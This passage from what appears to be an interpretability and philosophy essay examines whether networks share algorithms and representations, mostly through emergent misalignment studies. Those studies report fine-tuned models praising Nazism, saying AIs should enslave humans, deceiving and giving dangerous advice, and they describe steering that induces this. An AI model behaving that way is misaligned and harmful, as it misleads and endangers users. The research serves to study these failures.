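With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, six circles are enough for n = 113 and eight for n = 1,130. Networks need few circles even for large n, and the number that trained networks used grew roughly logarithmically with n. In networks with one to four layers, replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact. But the simplest networks, with one layer and no learned encoding of the numbers, use about n/2 circles, far more than the algorithm needs, and the researchers don't know why.

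Whether a clock and a pizza are one realizer or two depends on the description:

| Level of description | Are a clock and a pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes |
| Abstract algorithm | Yes: both narrow down the answer on several circles |
| Circuit | No: one adds angles and the other averages positions |
| Choice of circles | Not necessarily, and two clocks can differ too |
| Weights | No |

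Polger and Shapiro's test asks whether two realizers do the job in different ways, so it can't be applied until someone decides which row describes "the way". The useful level for a law is the coarsest one at which the differences it leaves out don't affect the predictions. The top row is enough to predict which answer an accurate network gives, but predicting how confident it is about 1 + 6 might require the circuit.

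Modular addition is an easy case, though, because there are only n² possible sums (3,481 when n is 59). If a network answers them all correctly, there are no new sums on which it could fail. The bracket networks were just as accurate on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones.

### Matching networks without naming the algorithm

Some differences between networks may come from the researcher's choice of coordinates. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. If someone rotated this list, as one might turn a map, and adjusted the weights to match, the network would behave as before. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that networks with different random seeds differ largely by such a rotation.

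McCann trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite one network's activations as features, then applied it to networks that differed only in random seed. In most layers, it did worse than always guessing the average activation. With a single rotation fitted on one batch of text, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variation in activations. This held for nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and results were similar for a much smaller network.

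These figures make the match look closer than it is. In the small network, the same tool recovered 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same overall statistics as the activations. A high score could therefore mean only that two networks' activations spread out in similar directions. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. Rotation raised the average correlation in Pythia from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is a real improvement but well short of identity. In the small network, the weights still differed after alignment, and the effects of removing each component in one network correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another. Rotation removes a trivial difference that would inflate the count of realizers, but other differences remain. Nobody has yet tested the idea on models with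 10 billion parameters or more.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test works as follows:

1. Make variants of the first network by altering parts that don't matter to the task.
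2. Check whether the first network's activations are more like a variant's or more like the second network's.
3. Repeat with the networks' roles reversed, and with many variants.

Two networks score near 1 if a network's own variants are no closer to it than the other network is, and 0 if the variants are always closer. The comparison doesn't count a rotation of the activations as a difference.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 networks that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Those with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting networks scored only 0.01 against counting networks. Sun and Toneva also compared language models completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, and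 John gave the drink to". These models averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but 0.13 between the families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

That is close to Kim's picture, with each model family as its own structure type for this task. A test like this could help researchers decide how far to extend a law before they understand the mechanism behind it, but its result still depends on the level of detail in the interpretation. Sun and Toneva point out that if an interpretation includes every detail of a circuit, only that circuit implements it, and if it includes only inputs and outputs, every circuit with the same behavior does.

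### Whether representations converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much more ambitious *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models have different architectures and one learns from images and another from text. Early evidence came from similarity scores that rose with model size.

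*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that much of this rise is an artifact. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so larger models tend to score higher by chance. Wider layers can also inflate the scores. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two models, measuring the scores that arise by chance, and adjusting the original scores accordingly.

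This correction removed most of the growth in *global* similarity, which compares the overall arrangement of all the inputs, but *local* similarity remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger models increasingly match in which inputs are nearest neighbors, but not in how far apart the inputs are. Two models might both place a picture of a wolf next to a picture of a husky, but at different distances.

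Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction can itself remove the growth in global similarity because of how it treats the best score among many layers, so global convergence remains an open question. Researchers now often use *strong* universality to mean that representations converge on a shared form, and *weak* universality to mean that only the algorithms or recurring patterns of computation converge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the strong version as less well supported and its evidence as fragile. If only the weak version is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

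*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence on similar representations, because similar internal states may track correlations in the data rather than the same things in the world. The frog that snaps at both flies and black dots raises the same difficulty, since its internal state could represent either. A plainer explanation for convergence is that today's models learn from photographs and text that people made, so their similarities could come from that shared source as well as from the world.

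For laws about goals, the more important limit is that the hypothesis concerns how models represent the world, not what they do with those representations. If it were true, a method for reading one model's beliefs might be easier to apply to another model. But two CoinRun agents could represent the coin, the wall and the monsters identically while one headed for the coin and the other ran past it.

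## Emergent misalignment as a test of shared high-level dispositions

The best-studied candidate for a shared disposition in large language models is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Several training sets on different subjects seem to have this effect. If they all produce one disposition, a law could refer to that disposition without mentioning the training data, the weights or the circuits.

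*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also praised Nazi ideology, asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate depends a good deal on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48.

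Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

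### A disposition, not yet a goal

A tendency to give harmful answers is not a goal, since a model could produce them by imitating the way villains talk, without trying to achieve anything. Betley and colleagues call the behavior "diffuse, non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, the failure in the CoinRun experiments.

To call the disposition a goal, we would need evidence that the model keeps working toward a particular outcome as circumstances change. Suppose a user says they always do the opposite of what the model recommends. A model that aims to harm this user should recommend the safe option, whereas one merely disposed to give bad advice will recommend the dangerous one. Testers would have to check that the model had understood what the user said. They would also want to see the model pursue the same outcome over many steps and find another way when someone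 blocked the first.

Betley and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models were more willing to deceive, but they did not identify an outcome that the deception served. The disposition is still a useful test case because a law about it would have to meet much the same conditions as a law about a goal.

### Signs of a common variable

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues calculated the difference between each fine-tuned model's average activations for misaligned answers and for aligned ones. This difference gave a direction in the space of activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Daniel Arturi and colleagues reported a similar result for the weights, where the changes from different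 training sets lay in overlapping subspaces (small sets of directions).

Nadaf looked for the common variable before any harmful training had taken place. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model took the speaker to be. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, and the resulting subspaces overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would. Nadaf then intervened on the part they shared:

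| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training, with the shared subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same training, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, with the shared subspace added at increasing strength | 0% rising to 45.4% |

This is good evidence that the subspace affects the disposition. But besides blocking the spread, the first intervention stopped the model from giving the bad advice that the training was meant to teach, so the model may have been unable to learn to be a bad adviser. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may have come from other mechanisms, or the removal may have been less effective at that stage.

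Other studies connect the disposition to fictional characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was the most effective at steering the original model toward misalignment. In the pretraining data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

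### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Even if models contain such a variable, we need to know why training changes it. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow behavior if researchers add a penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere. But the general solution was more efficient (it reached a lower training loss) and more stable (it held up better under small disturbances).

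This could be the explanation that Kim's challenge calls for. The narrow solution requires a tendency to give bad advice and some way of confining it to medicine. Since every training example is about medicine, the confinement never improves the score. If the original model already has an easy way to act like a bad adviser, training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports could produce the same general behavior, whatever the subject. If the training data also included good advice on other subjects, confining the bad advice to medicine would improve the score, so the explanation suggests that the bad advice would no longer spread to those subjects.

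The account is still far from a renormalization argument, because nobody has derived how quickly the influence of the subject should fade. But another detail of training, the schedule for changing the step size, does seem not to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several such schedules. Runs with lower training loss generally produced more misaligned models. They looked for exceptions, in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another. The largest exception was about four points out of 100 on sets of 200 or more questions but as large as 19 points on sets of 24, which suggests that the apparent exceptions were mostly noise.

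### Three fine-tunes and three attention heads

If different training sets lead to one disposition, the resulting models might also share a circuit. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They then searched each version for the attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment:

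1. They used 50 prompts, each paired with an aligned and a misaligned answer, to find the model's misalignment direction.
2. They copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward that direction.
3. They ranked all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the top five.

Three heads appeared in the top five for every version. If the lists had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about 1 in 1,000.

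Next, they let each fine-tuned model answer questions while its five selected heads produced what they would have produced in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Selected heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
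| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Reverting the selected heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models and two fifths in the medical one, without making the answers less coherent.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads between models. In this test, they measured how strongly a model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. The financial model's average preference was 0.013 normally and −0.107 with the three heads reverted. Substituting the medical model's head outputs raised it to −0.037, restoring 0.070 of the lost 0.120, or a little under 60%. Across all six pairings, the average recovery ranged from 59% to 119%.

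The test set was small, with nine prompts and 16 answers to each. For the medical model, the selected heads outperformed random ones by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). The medical model had also written all the fixed answers, so the test may have favored its style. The transfer test did not involve free answers, and there is no evidence that the five heads are the whole circuit.

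Taken at face value, the result supports reduction. Within this family, being broadly misaligned may largely consist in certain heads doing a certain job. That would allow the kind of law Kim expected, one restricted to a single type of structure. The second condition, that the realizers differ, would then fail.

However, the three models were all fine-tuned from the same model. Their heads already had their positions and most of their functions before the fine-tuning, which made comparatively small changes. The shared heads are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence, and they may reflect this Qwen model more than misalignment. I think both readings are right, but the second limits how far the first extends. The same caution applies to Nadaf's finding that three fine-tuned models had shifted in similar directions (0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes), because those models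 also started from a common model.

The training sets were not very independent either. In both studies, all three consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad advice.

### Changing the form of the data

Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether this common form caused the agreement. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example as a function that returns the wrong answer about who can donate blood, and rewrote insecure code as advice. With the same content, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

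The misalignment directions were also no longer consistently similar. In one model, Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Li, Dai and colleagues then tested the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. That increase should not happen if the two directions represent one variable.

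In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied the subject and the task of prompts independently. They paired three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing) and trained a model on each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. The earlier studies had mostly changed the subject and kept the task, so they had varied the feature that makes less difference to whether misalignment spreads.

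Differences in response length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also looked for the sudden internal change that earlier work had reported at the onset of misalignment, but found nothing that reliably coincided with it. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but they conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate its robustness.

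Some of the variation comes from the model's earlier training. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, which is hard to explain if the model is simply learning to be a bad character.

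The role of intent is also less clear than the original experiment suggested. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material and found the reverse of the original pattern. The code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time without the educational framing and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with it.

### One variable or several

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch proposed a way to measure how much a single variable leaves out. They describe variables in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned or how wordy it is, and call them *order parameters*, a term from physics. A language model judges each answer on one of these variables, and the researchers then calculate what percentage of the total change in a model's outputs the judgments capture.

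Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of harmful answers from 0% to 40%. On whether an answer is harmful, the models before and after fine-tuning then differ by 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If their full distributions of answers differ by 0.8 on the same scale, harmfulness accounts for half of the change. No question can account for more than all of it, because sorting answers into categories only discards information. Arnold and Lörch's method divides the change into percentages for several aspects, of which alignment is one. A law about harm can leave out wordiness, but the law is doubtful if harm itself has several components that vary separately.

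It apparently does. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior in each of the 104 results, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

change = (new rate − old rate)/(1 − old rate)

For instance, a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The usual score, based on the original eight questions, was a good guide to the average change but left 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most, four times what measurement noise would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the usual questions, but their discrimination measure rose by 0.18.

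This casts doubt on the third condition, that the realizer adds nothing once the higher-level variable is known. Two models can be equally misaligned by the usual score while one lies more and the other discriminates more, and knowing how each was trained may help predict which. Part of the difference could be chance, since each combination had only one training run. A law with several variables might also predict better than a law with one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning weakened some features and strengthened others, which is another reason to expect several variables. Strengthening the weakened features could realign a model, but weakening many of them in the original model did little to misalign it.

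The evidence also counts against the fourth condition, that different ways of producing the disposition have the same effects. Li, Dai and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models told in a prompt to be evil and models shown eight evil answers in the prompt. The fine-tuned models gave less evil answers the further a question was from the training data, as measured by the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.75. The correlation was −0.08 for the models told to be evil and +0.43 for those shown evil answers. If all three methods produced the same evil persona, these correlations should be more similar.

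On the fifth condition, findings carry over reasonably well between subjects but much less well between tasks and formats, and they may not carry over to another parent model. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the fine-tuning method may have left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched.

A narrower law could still hold, perhaps one about models that share a parent and were trained on bad advice. Researchers might be able to set the law's range in advance using a question's distance from the training data, which they can measure before fine-tuning. But distance predicts scores only for questions that differ in meaning. When Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the scores for its different versions typically spread over 50 points or more out of 100, and distance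 predicted almost none of the variation.
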